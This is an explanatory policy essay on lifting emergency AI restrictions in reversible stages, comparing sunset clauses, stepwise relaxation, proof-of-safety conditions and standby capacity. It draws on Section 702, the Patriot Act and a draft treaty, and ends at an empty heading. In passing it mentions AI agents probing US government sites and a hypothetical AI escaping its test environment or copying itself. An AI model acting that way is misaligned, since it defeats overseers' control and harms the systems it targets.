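# Winding down emergency AI safety restrictions in stages, with a way to bring them back

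## What emergency AI restrictions are and what it takes to wind them down

An emergency AI restriction is a limit on building, releasing or using AI that is meant to be temporary. A government, a group of states or an AI company imposes it quickly in response to a perceived serious danger. The wind-down runs from the first loosening until the restriction ends or ordinary rules replace it. The hard part is relaxing the restriction gradually while keeping the ability to bring it back, since the people who lift it will rarely be certain that the danger has passed.

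Existing law offers little guidance on winding down emergency AI restrictions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping an AI system, and none fully sets out when a stopped system may restart. Treaties are not much more helpful. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews the main arms-control treaties and several environmental ones, and finds none with criteria that would end the whole agreement once the parties had met them. Instead, the texts mostly cover a state's withdrawal before the treaty has reached its goal.

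Until recently, discussion of emergency AI restrictions was hypothetical. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, then lifted them 18 days later (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). By early September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their own training.

### Training, running and copying a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. To train a model, the developer runs an immense number of examples through it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, until the model has learned the patterns in the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the main phase of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model,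 partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less equipment than training it. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes a handful. The weights are also easy to copy. Those of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Anyone with a copy and a few suitable chips can run the model, and Barnett writes that no one has yet solved the problem of proving to someone else that every copy is gone.

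This is why so many proposals aim at training and the computing power ("compute") it uses. An AI model's technical ingredients are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms spread like any other information, but compute depends on chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute convenient to limit. It is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that an authority can physically keep someone away from the chips. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count the arithmetic operations that go into a model. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the machines needed for fabrication.

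Sastry and colleagues also describe weaknesses of compute limits. Some narrow models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and a limit gives people a reason to evade it. The weakness that matters most for a wind-down is that algorithms improve. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold to sixtyfold each year. Even at the low end, an unchanged limit loosens without anyone deciding to loosen it, because after two years a developer who stays within it can build what would have taken nine times the limit at the start.

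### The kinds of restriction

A training pause temporarily stops some or all training, and a company can end it one project at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models, after which its largest planned run stayed on hold.

A training compute cap limits how much computation may be used to train one model. It is the easiest restriction to relax gradually, because doing so only requires raising a number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times that. Even a cap this low would not stop AI from improving, because, as Finke points out, better data and algorithms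 would continue to improve the models that fit under it.

Release and export restrictions limit who can access a model but leave the model in existence. The June 2026 controls, which barred foreign nationals from the two Anthropic models, were of this type. An authority can loosen such a restriction by allowing more users, but how well it can tighten it again depends on what those users received. The company can cut off users who reach the model over the internet, but not those who have downloaded the weights. Export controls can also apply to chips, which are hard to get back once they have left the country.

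Limits on use leave the model available but block certain purposes, such as writing attack code or helping with a biological weapon. The company often enforces them with a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and it can adjust how strict the classifier is. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so relaxing the limit can simply mean shrinking that margin.

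Limits on research are the most contested kind of restriction. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but propose it anyway, because algorithmic progress would otherwise weaken their cap. They would restrict only work that advances general AI capabilities or that would make the rules harder to verify. They would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, and they think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter. Reversible steps make least sense for this kind of restriction, because a regulator can forbid new papers but can't withdraw ideas that have already been published.

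### How a restriction ends

A restriction can end all at once, when whoever imposed it withdraws it, or on a date its drafters set in advance. It can end in steps, as when a regulator raises a cap several times or a government clears one group of users after another. It can also be replaced by ordinary law, with a permanent regime of licences, tests or reporting duties taking over part of its content. Real cases mix these approaches. For example, a government might relax a restriction in steps and also set a deadline for the last step, or write the last step into a permanent statute.

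Finke supplies two useful terms for winding down a restriction in steps. A relaxation condition, once met, loosens the restriction by one step. A termination condition is a relaxation condition that ends the restriction altogether. As made-up examples, "Raise the cap tenfold once outside testers have failed for six months to break the model's safeguards" would be a relaxation condition, and "abolish the cap once the signatories agree that developers can reliably control such systems" would be a termination condition. The line between the two is not always clear because, as Finke observes, a cap raised far enough is equivalent to no cap. A series of modest relaxations can therefore end a restriction without anyone deciding to end it.

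Someone who wants the steps to be reversible has several parts to work with:

- A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless someone acts to renew it.
- A trigger is an observation, agreed in advance, that starts a review, a further step or a reinstatement.
- An observation interval is the minimum wait between two steps, so that the effects of one can show before the next.
- Snapback is reinstatement that happens by default once a party invokes it, unless there is a decision to stop it.
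- Standby capacity means the legal powers, equipment, monitoring and trained people that stay ready after a restriction has gone.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping frontier AI development worldwide on demand, and argues for building it before anyone has agreed to a stop. Standby capacity, a less ambitious idea, is the part of such a system that remains after restrictions are wound down.

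For example, a regulator might raise a compute cap tenfold, then wait six months before considering another rise, while its inspectors stay in the large data centres. If one of the agreed triggers occurred, such as an AI system breaking out of its test environment, any member of the regulator's board could invoke the snapback. The old cap would then return after thirty days unless the board voted to keep the new one. The regulator's whole authority would lapse after three years unless the legislature renewed it. At every point, a default applies unless someone acts to change it. These numbers are invented, but whoever drafts a real scheme has to pick some, and any of them could turn out badly wrong. Thirty days, for instance, may be far too long if the AI system can copy itself.

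A two-threshold rule also helps keep a restriction from being repeatedly lifted and reimposed. It lifts the restriction only at a lower level of danger than the level that reimposes it. For example, a regulator might reimpose the cap when serious incidents reach five a month and lift it only when they fall below two. If the regulator instead lifted the cap at four, ordinary month-to-month variation could switch it on and off indefinitely, at great expense to everyone trying to plan around it. Household thermostats use the same approach, which engineers call hysteresis.

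### Lifting too early and lifting too late

Perez observes that an escalator's stop button can fail in opposite ways. Nobody presses it while a passenger is trapped, or someone presses it for no reason and the jolt injures riders. Winding down restrictions can also go wrong in two opposite ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related "evidence dilemma" in AI policy generally, in which acting early risks useless or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed.

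The harm from lifting a restriction too early depends on what developers do before the authority reinstates it. If a company only reopened access to a model on its own servers, it can close access again, and the harm is limited to what users did in the meantime. But once a developer has trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, an authority that wants to contain it has to police the running of models as well as training, which means monitoring even small clusters of chips. If the developer also publishes the weights, no one can recall them. Barnett rates both the training and the release of such a model "almost impossible" to reverse. On that view, even quickly reinstating a restriction may not repair the harm from lifting it too early.

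Lifting restrictions too late means losing the good that the restricted systems would have done in medicine and science as well as business. Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt that could last decades, list further drawbacks of their proposal: losses to industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information to foreign inspectors, and some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. A long restriction may also weaken over time as algorithms improve and states outside the agreement catch up. Leaders could eventually have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of dropping the agreement, as Scher and colleagues concede. Keeping the restrictions is therefore less safe than it appears, though someone who accepts Scher and colleagues' estimate of the danger (they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable) will still strongly prefer it.

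The harm from lifting a restriction too early is also easier to see than the harm from lifting it too late. An accident has identifiable victims, but nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from a drug that went undiscovered because a restriction ran two years too long. This gives a cautious official a reason to wait. Companies with money tied up in the restricted technology push for an earlier lifting. Finke expects them to put substantial effort into satisfying a relaxation condition regardless of its purpose, and he notes that another actor may spend resources on keeping the restriction in place even after safe development has become possible. A condition that would otherwise track the danger well may become unreliable if people game it because billions of dollars depend on the result.

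### Four positions and what divides them

Proposals for handling emergency AI restrictions fall roughly into four positions. The first would have the restrictions expire on a set date, so that anyone who wants to keep them has to make the case again. The second would keep them until developers or scientists have shown that it is safe to proceed. The third would lift them in reversible steps and learn from each. The fourth, permanent readiness, is more about what remains after a restriction ends than when it ends, and would keep powers, equipment and expertise in reserve indefinitely.

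These are partly compatible: a stepwise plan can include a sunset clause, and readiness can accompany any of the others. But they lead to different outcomes when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with AI. If nobody can show whether the danger persists or has passed, a restriction with a sunset clause lapses, one that can be lifted only after proof of safety stays in place, and a stepwise one stays where the last step left it.

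Which of those outcomes is best depends largely on facts. The case for expiry dates rests largely on the suspicion that temporary measures don't end by themselves. If they usually do, a fixed date adds little and risks ending a measure at a bad moment. The case for lifting restrictions in steps assumes both that a small loosening gives warning before a large harm and that a lifted measure can be brought back. If either assumption is false, the case for keeping restrictions until there is proof of safety looks much stronger. The case for readiness also assumes that measures can be brought back, but only by those who have prepared beforehand. There is very little evidence on any of this from the history of AI, but a good deal from public health, finance and sanctions.

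All four also raise the question of who decides. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that when OpenAI stopped training for a second time in September 2026, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This is a condition for relaxing the restriction, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition, although its revenue depends on the answer.

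## The case for restrictions that expire on a set date

Sunset clauses are meant to stop governments from keeping emergency powers too long, and their record is mixed. Legislatures have repeatedly renewed security powers, often with hardly any debate, but the US ban on assault weapons, which a powerful lobby opposed, expired on schedule. AI restrictions would burden a few very rich companies, so they are more likely than surveillance powers to expire on schedule, which is desirable only if the danger has passed by then.

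### Why emergency powers outlast emergencies

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that crises act on government like a ratchet. He traced how the US federal government took on new powers in the two world wars, the Depression and later upheavals, and how it gave some back each time but never returned to its earlier path. Often it kept a legal power rather than a larger budget. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the war against Germany, and Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in March 1933 to close every bank in the country.

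Higgs argues that emergency programmes last partly because the people who gain from them organise to keep them, and partly because the public gets used to them. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have replied that ratchet theories seldom explain why change should go in only one direction. Governments do end some emergency measures. The United States, for example, dropped rationing and most price controls within about two years of the end of the Second World War.

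The ratchet effect is probably also stronger for some AI restrictions than for others. A cap on training compute costs a few companies a lot of money, and they can afford to lobby officials constantly about it. The export controls of June 2026 lasted only 18 days. But a restriction can also come with powers for an agency to inspect data centres, read companies' test results or decide who gets access to the best models. The agency has reasons to keep those powers whether or not the danger persists, and most citizens would hardly notice. A sunset clause is therefore probably more useful for those powers than for the cap itself.

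Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that security laws shift power towards the executive and that expiry dates return some of it to Congress. The main examples are the authorisations for military force that Congress passed in 2001 and 2002 without end dates. Lauenroth thinks sunset clauses would "almost certainly" have produced a narrower counterterrorism authorisation over time. Nobody can check that, and Congress's handling of the Patriot Act, which did have expiry dates, gives some reason to doubt it.

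### What changes when the default changes

As Gersen (2007) explains in *Temporary Legislation*, a temporary law and an otherwise identical permanent one differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. That difference matters a great deal because passing any law is so laborious. During a debate in the first US Congress over whether a tax law should have an end date, Elbridge Gerry argued that without one, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal.

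A hypothetical example shows how much an expiry date can matter. Suppose that, a few years after an emergency, the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70% chance of wanting to keep an AI restriction, independently of one another. Repealing a permanent restriction requires all three to want it gone (ignoring veto overrides). The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, so the restriction has about a 97% chance of surviving. Renewing an expiring restriction requires all three to want to keep it, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Real politicians bargain and follow their parties, so actual renewals succeed far more often than this, but an expiring restriction is still less likely to survive than a permanent one.

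Gersen argues that legislators respond to a new risk when they know least about it, and that people tend to overestimate dangers that are recent and vivid. An expiry date delays the long-term commitment until some of the fear has faded and more facts are available, though it does not correct the overestimate itself. Gersen therefore favours a presumption that laws on newly recognised risks should be temporary. He adds that the public may instead have underestimated the danger until something went wrong, in which case acting on public alarm is less of a mistake than it looks.

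Repeated votes may also make lobbyists more honest. Companies often know more than legislators do and have reasons to hide damaging information. Gersen argues that if companies will need the same legislators again in two years, they can expect to be punished for misleading them. This fits AI well, since developers know things about their unreleased models that no regulator does. A renewal date also puts the subject on a crowded agenda and obliges somebody to reset a compute cap if better algorithms have made it less effective. Gersen cites a finding that expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs in 1992.

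Temporary laws have costs, several of which Gersen concedes. Legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary, which would waste the better information they get later. Temporary laws also seem to be easier to pass. The foreword to a report by Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) lists this among the attractions of sunset clauses, since critics of a crisis law can accept it more easily if they will get to revisit it. But the promise that a measure is temporary can also win votes for something that lasts a long time. According to AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016), a plan to give Australia's intelligence agency, ASIO, special powers won support from both main parties only once it included a three-year sunset clause. Parliament then extended the powers by ten years in 2006, and removed the power to detain people for questioning only in 2020.

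Kysar (2011) rejects the informational argument altogether. She expects lawmakers to be unable to judge whether a sunset clause is appropriate or how long it should run. This is a serious objection for AI, since a legislature that chose a five-year term in December 2021 would have done so a year before ChatGPT existed. But a legislature that writes a permanent rule lacks the same knowledge, and a wrong guess about a term is easier to correct than a wrong guess about a permanent restriction. That advantage holds only if the harm from an early lapse is reversible, and with AI it may not be.

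### Ways to write the clause

In the simplest version, the restriction ends on a set date, and bringing it back requires a new law. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, thinks this is often right for emergencies such as pandemics, partly because a clear end makes legislators and the public more willing to back strong measures. He worries about rules that outlive their purpose. One of his examples is the American rule that a trucker who stops on the roadside must set out warning triangles. The rule made sense when every truck had a driver, but it would require a driverless truck to carry a person just to put out the triangles.

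In a renewal by vote, the legislature votes yes or no on extending the existing text. This is quicker than passing a new law, so it lowers the risk that a restriction lapses because of a crowded timetable, but legislators often cannot amend the text. The drafters must also decide how long an extension lasts and whether there can be more than one.

Expiry with mandatory review adds an investigation before the vote. Many US states use this for regulatory boards. Mercatus Center (2015) describes review cycles that typically run from four to twelve years, in which legislative staff or state auditors recommend ending the law or board, changing it or keeping it as it is. Frazier wants AI laws to set out the criteria for such a review in advance. Otherwise, he warns, the review may leave out critical information, and companies will not know whether the law will survive. He suggests that university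 centres on AI law could carry out the review. He also proposes sunrise clauses, under which a law takes effect only after the regulator has shown that it can enforce it. There is no time for that in an emergency, but a legislature could reasonably ask for the same proof at the first renewal.

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a stricter design in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the short version that he wrote for The American Prospect, the president may act alone for only a week or two. The emergency powers then lapse unless a majority of both houses votes to continue them, and that vote holds for two months. The next extension needs 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. In a single chamber of 100 members, all of them voting, the scheme works out like this:

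| Vote | Time since the emergency began | Votes needed to continue | Members who can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | about 2 weeks | 51 | 50 |
| 2 | about 2½ months | 60 | 41 |
| 3 | about 4½ months | 70 | 31 |
| 4 and later | from about 6½ months, every 2 months | 80 | 21 |

Suppose 90 members of a 100-seat chamber support the powers at the first vote, 78 at the second and 68 at the third. The powers lapse after about four and a half months, although more than two-thirds of the chamber still wants them. Under simple majority voting, they would continue for as long as 51 members agreed. Ackerman says he has "no stake in these particular details", but he wants the emergency to become harder to sustain the longer it lasts, so that a government cannot rely on the support it had in the first week.

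Ackerman designed his rule of rising majorities for terrorism, where an attack causes panic that then subsides. He expects it to end emergency powers fairly quickly except during the worst attacks. The danger from AI may not subside. If training a certain kind of model would be catastrophic, it will be just as catastrophic eight months later, and any fall in support for a cap would reflect fatigue or lobbying rather than greater safety. Once renewal required 80 votes out of 100, the companies could block it by winning over only 21 members. Rising majorities look better suited to the intrusive powers around a restriction, such as searching data centres or questioning researchers. A legislature could require 80 votes to keep those powers and 51 to keep the cap.

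### Whether laws with expiry dates end

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how often legislatures renew temporary laws. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, noted a "dearth" of empirical work despite plenty of theory. Five years later, the foreword to Molloy and colleagues' report said that sunset clauses had rarely been studied seriously. The evidence therefore consists of individual cases, and the famous ones are not a random sample.

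The best-known case supports pessimists about expiry dates. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with sixteen surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006 and set new expiry dates for the other two, which covered roving wiretaps and demands for business records. It extended those two several more times, along with a 2004 power to monitor suspected terrorists who had no known link to a foreign group. All three lapsed on 15 March 2020, and the House and Senate then failed to agree on a text to revive them. Investigators could still use the powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

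Fourteen of the sixteen provisions therefore faced only one renewal deadline. The two that kept their expiration dates worked out better for reformers. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of them, the business-records provision, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that provision came up for renewal in 2015, Congress renewed it but ended the bulk collection. Snowden's disclosures created the pressure for change, and the deadline kept Congress from ignoring the matter.

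Renewal debates are often perfunctory. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* gives British examples. In 2003, only four members of the House of Lords, including the responsible minister, spoke in the debate on renewing the power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely. In 2006, thirteen MPs attended the first debate on renewing the law behind control orders, which placed terrorist suspects under severe restrictions without a trial. Parliamentary procedure often limits such debates to 90 minutes. These examples fit Gersen's fear that legislators would have better information at the second vote but not use it.

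The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 suggests that whoever holds emergency powers should not be the one who renews them. Congress passed it to stop presidents from leaving emergencies open for decades. Under the Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the Federal Register continuing it, and both houses must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. More than forty emergencies were still in force in 2025, the oldest dating from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government assets during the hostage crisis. Congress ignored the six-monthly reviews for over forty years. It first voted to end an emergency in 2019, but Donald Trump, who had declared that emergency to fund a border wall, vetoed the resolution. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, with Joe Biden's signature.

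One of these emergencies involved export controls, the type of restriction that the US government applied to AI models in June 2026. The law behind most US export controls expired in August 2001, but George W. Bush declared a national emergency and kept the controls in force under separate emergency powers. He and his successors renewed that emergency every year for seventeen years, until Congress passed a new export control statute in 2018, this time without an expiry date.

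Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 is closer to what advocates of sunset clauses have in mind. It became law on 25 March 2020 with a two-year limit on most of its provisions, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep the temporary ones. MPs never voted to end them, and in September 2020 they voted 330 to 24 to keep them. But ministers dropped parts of the Act early. They ended changes to the rules on mental health detention in England in December 2020, a dozen other provisions in July 2021, and the powers to detain potentially infectious people and close schools later that year. Most of what remained expired on schedule in March 2022, but ministers kept a few provisions, mainly on court hearings, for another six months.

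The Coronavirus Act 2020 largely ended when its drafters intended, but it did not contain the restrictions that most people remember. Ministers imposed England's lockdowns mainly under a permanent public health statute from 1984, and lifted them through a separate series of steps. A sunset clause in an emergency AI law could likewise fail to cover the main restrictions if the government can impose them under other laws, such as export control laws.

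### The lapse of Section 702

The most recent test came on 12 June 2026, when Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expired without Congress renewing it. The law allowed US agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 and renewed it repeatedly, always with an expiry date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called this probably the first meaningful lapse in the law's history, although the Senate had also missed its midnight deadline by a little in 2024.

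Section 702 lapsed over disputes that had little to do with whether the United States needed less foreign intelligence. According to the government, more than 60% of the president's daily briefing relies on information collected under Section 702, Michigan Public (2026) reported. A week before the deadline, seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in a procedural vote, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had turned against renewal after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blamed Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill that he could not pass. An expiring compute cap could also lapse because of a political dispute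 unrelated to AI.

The surveillance continued. Section 702 operates through yearly certifications approved by a special court, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain in effect until their own expiry dates. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, says the current certifications expire in March 2027 because the court approved them on 17 March 2026. Companies must keep complying until then. Yahoo tested a similar clause in 2008 by refusing to follow a directive after an earlier surveillance law had expired, and the court ruled that the directive still bound the company. Once the current orders expire, the government will generally have to seek an individual court order for each target.

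This arrangement has some merit for AI. A law could expire while the specific orders under it, each addressed to a named developer or data centre, stayed in force for a fixed period. That would give legislators time to recover from a missed deadline and keep developers from all starting to train on the same day. But the expiry date would put less pressure on legislators to settle the question if they knew that nothing would happen for nine months. The executive might also continue the restrictions without new legislation. The Congressional Research Service reports that shortly before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap.

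Renewal fights have also changed how agencies use the power. When Congress extended Section 702 in 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' messages into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites FBI figures showing that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The expiry date explains only part of the drop, because the FBI had these rules before Congress enacted them. Still, an agency that must soon ask for renewal has a good reason to improve its conduct beforehand.

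Events since the lapse show that supporters can choose when to seek renewal. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterm elections, and privacy advocates expect the new Congress to be more open to a warrant requirement. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new members arrive. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act before then because "it's going to be a very different 702" next year. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who opposes renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to winning them (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill.

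Gersen points out that a law's temporary label alone is a poor guide to how long it will last, since legislatures often extend temporary laws and sometimes repeal permanent ones. He contrasts the Patriot Act, which was extended, with the federal ban on certain assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit and let lapse despite proposals to make it permanent. The security agencies wanted to keep the Patriot Act powers, and most of the people under surveillance did not know they were being watched, whereas gun owners and manufacturers knew exactly what they were losing under the weapons ban and had an effective lobby. Several of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes also closed at the end of 2020 because the Treasury secretary declined to extend them, although the Fed wanted to keep them.

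Judging from a handful of cases, sunset clauses seem to work when a powerful group wants the law to end. AI developers are such a group, and to end a cap they would only need to keep one chamber of Congress from renewing it, rather than persuade Congress to repeal it. Critics of sunset clauses usually complain that legislatures renew everything. That complaint would then apply mainly to the government's inspection and access powers, while the limits on developers would be at greater risk of ending too soon.

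### Objections from the nature of AI

Finke warns that if companies are confident the signatories will not renew an international agreement, they could spend the remaining time preparing to expand development. They could buy chips, collect data, and test new algorithms in small runs that stay under the cap. If the cap were 10²⁴ operations, the level that Scher and colleagues propose, and a company had enough chips for a run of 10²⁶, its first run after the expiry date could use a hundred times as much compute as was permitted the day before. Nobody would have had a chance to study models trained with amounts of compute between those two levels.

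Drafters could extend the restriction to cover the preparations, for example by limiting how many chips a company may hold, but Finke notes that this makes the agreement harder to enforce. It would also restrict a lot of harmless activity, since the chips that serve a company's existing users can also train its next model. The surge may be smaller if companies doubt that the restriction will expire, since a company that thinks renewal is as likely as not has less reason to bet billions on the date. But this weakens the case for sunset clauses, because a more believable expiry gives companies more reason to prepare for it. Replacing the single date with a schedule of smaller increases would help more, though that would turn the plan into a stepwise one.

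The date also gives lobbyists a time to focus on. Finke describes the end of an agreement as a point around which interested parties could coordinate their efforts to influence the renewal. Gersen is less worried about lobbying over temporary laws in general. He argues that interest groups should pay less for a favour that lasts two years than for a permanent one, and he sees no clear reason to expect more lobbying in total. Companies could also seek the repeal of a permanent cap in any year. Alexander Hamilton, whom Gersen quotes, thought that recurring votes on the army's funding would help the public by giving the opposition regular occasions to warn them.

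Those replies assume that the losing side can recover from losing one vote. A surveillance law that lapses in June can return in December with little permanent damage. But if a compute cap lapses in June and a company trains a catastrophic model by October, renewing the cap in December will not remove the model. Supporters have to win every vote to keep the cap in place, so even with a 90% chance of renewal each time, it has about a 59% chance of surviving five votes. More frequent votes, which the ratchet argument supports, make this worse.

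The broadest objection is that a fixed date does not adjust to changes in the danger, which is why Finke rates fixed time limits low on accuracy. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START nuclear weapons treaty in July 1991 with a fifteen-year limit, and the Soviet Union had ceased to exist by the end of that year. In AI, even a two-year term can span several generations of models. An advocate of sunset clauses can answer that the date is meant to force a review, which the legislature can make as rigorous as it likes with published criteria and outside evaluators of the kind Frazier suggests. A date can also be a minimum rather than a maximum. When England reopened in 2021, the government named the earliest day for each step and could postpone it.

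This answer works as long as the legislature or the signatories can reach a decision. When they cannot, a true sunset clause ends the restriction as if they had chosen to end it. Finke's own proposal has this problem. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. If they still honestly disagreed after seven years about whether advanced AI was safe to build, the limits would end, and any party that thought it unsafe would have to negotiate a new agreement with states already free to build it.

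## The case for holding restrictions until safety has been shown

Under Finke's five-year agreement, the limits would end if the parties could not decide whether advanced AI was safe to build. Many of those most afraid of AI want the opposite default, in which a restriction stays until there is good evidence that lifting it is safe, however long that takes. This prevents restrictions from ending by accident, as they easily can under sunset clauses. But nobody has yet devised a test of safety that is both measurable and convincing, so such a restriction could last indefinitely, and some of its supporters accept that.

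### The draft treaty of November 2025

The most detailed proposal is the treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published in November 2025. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council.

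The treaty would let anyone carry out a training run of fewer than 10²² operations, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in about a week. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to disclose its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Larger runs would be illegal, although the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility within 120 days.

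The treaty has no end date. The council would hold a review conference every three years, but either the United States or China could veto any relaxation. In an urgent case, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules. The veto also lets either government block a relaxation for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance because it is behind and benefits from a halt. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during that year. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage its facilities or, as a last resort, bomb them.

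Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions, while leaving the details open:

- a strong field of alignment research (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
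- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution

They add that world leaders may also want solutions to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. The draft's article on duration mentions none of these conditions, so the signatories would still have to agree on them.

The global project is the easiest of the four to verify, since it either exists or doesn't. Finke doubts that states would create one, because it would take a perhaps unprecedented level of coordination and could become powerful compared with any single member. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the restrictions by not joining.

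The research record is harder to interpret because, while the cap holds, researchers would mostly study models trained below it. Scher and colleagues expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems, when humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, ten years of success with small models would be weak evidence about superintelligence. Researchers could study larger models under the exception for safety evaluations or within the global project, but that means relaxing the restriction before anyone has shown that doing so is safe.

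### Consensus, public support and proof

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which MIRI published six months before the draft treaty, describes a halt that would end more gradually. Some narrow AI systems, such as those for biology and medicine, would remain legal during the halt, and more activities would be permitted as researchers came to understand AI better. The halt could end once there was "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe, which might take years, decades or even centuries. This is much like lifting a restriction in steps, except that the evidence has to come before each step, whereas an advocate of reversible steps expects to get much of it by taking the step.

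The best-known statement of this position is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had collected more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026.

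Either half of this double test could keep the prohibition in force. Public support is easier to measure than safety, but the statement doesn't specify how much support is enough or which countries' citizens count. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports on a US poll that the institute released with the statement, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. If those answers are sincere, public support may largely follow scientific agreement, and requiring both would add less than it seems to.

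PauseAI, a volunteer movement, has used several standards for when restrictions should end. Its *FAQ* calls for a ban on more powerful general-purpose AI until people know how to build "provably safe AI" and have it under democratic control. In its *Mitigating pause failures*, the pause would end once there is a broad consensus that developers know how to build such systems safely. A more recent statement of its goal requires only that "we know how to keep them safe and under control".

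Restrictions could end at very different times depending on which of these wordings is used. Aviation engineers broadly agree that airliners are safe enough to fly, though nobody has proved that the next one won't crash. Requiring proof could keep AI restrictions in place for decades after most experts were satisfied.

### The 2023 debate over when to pause

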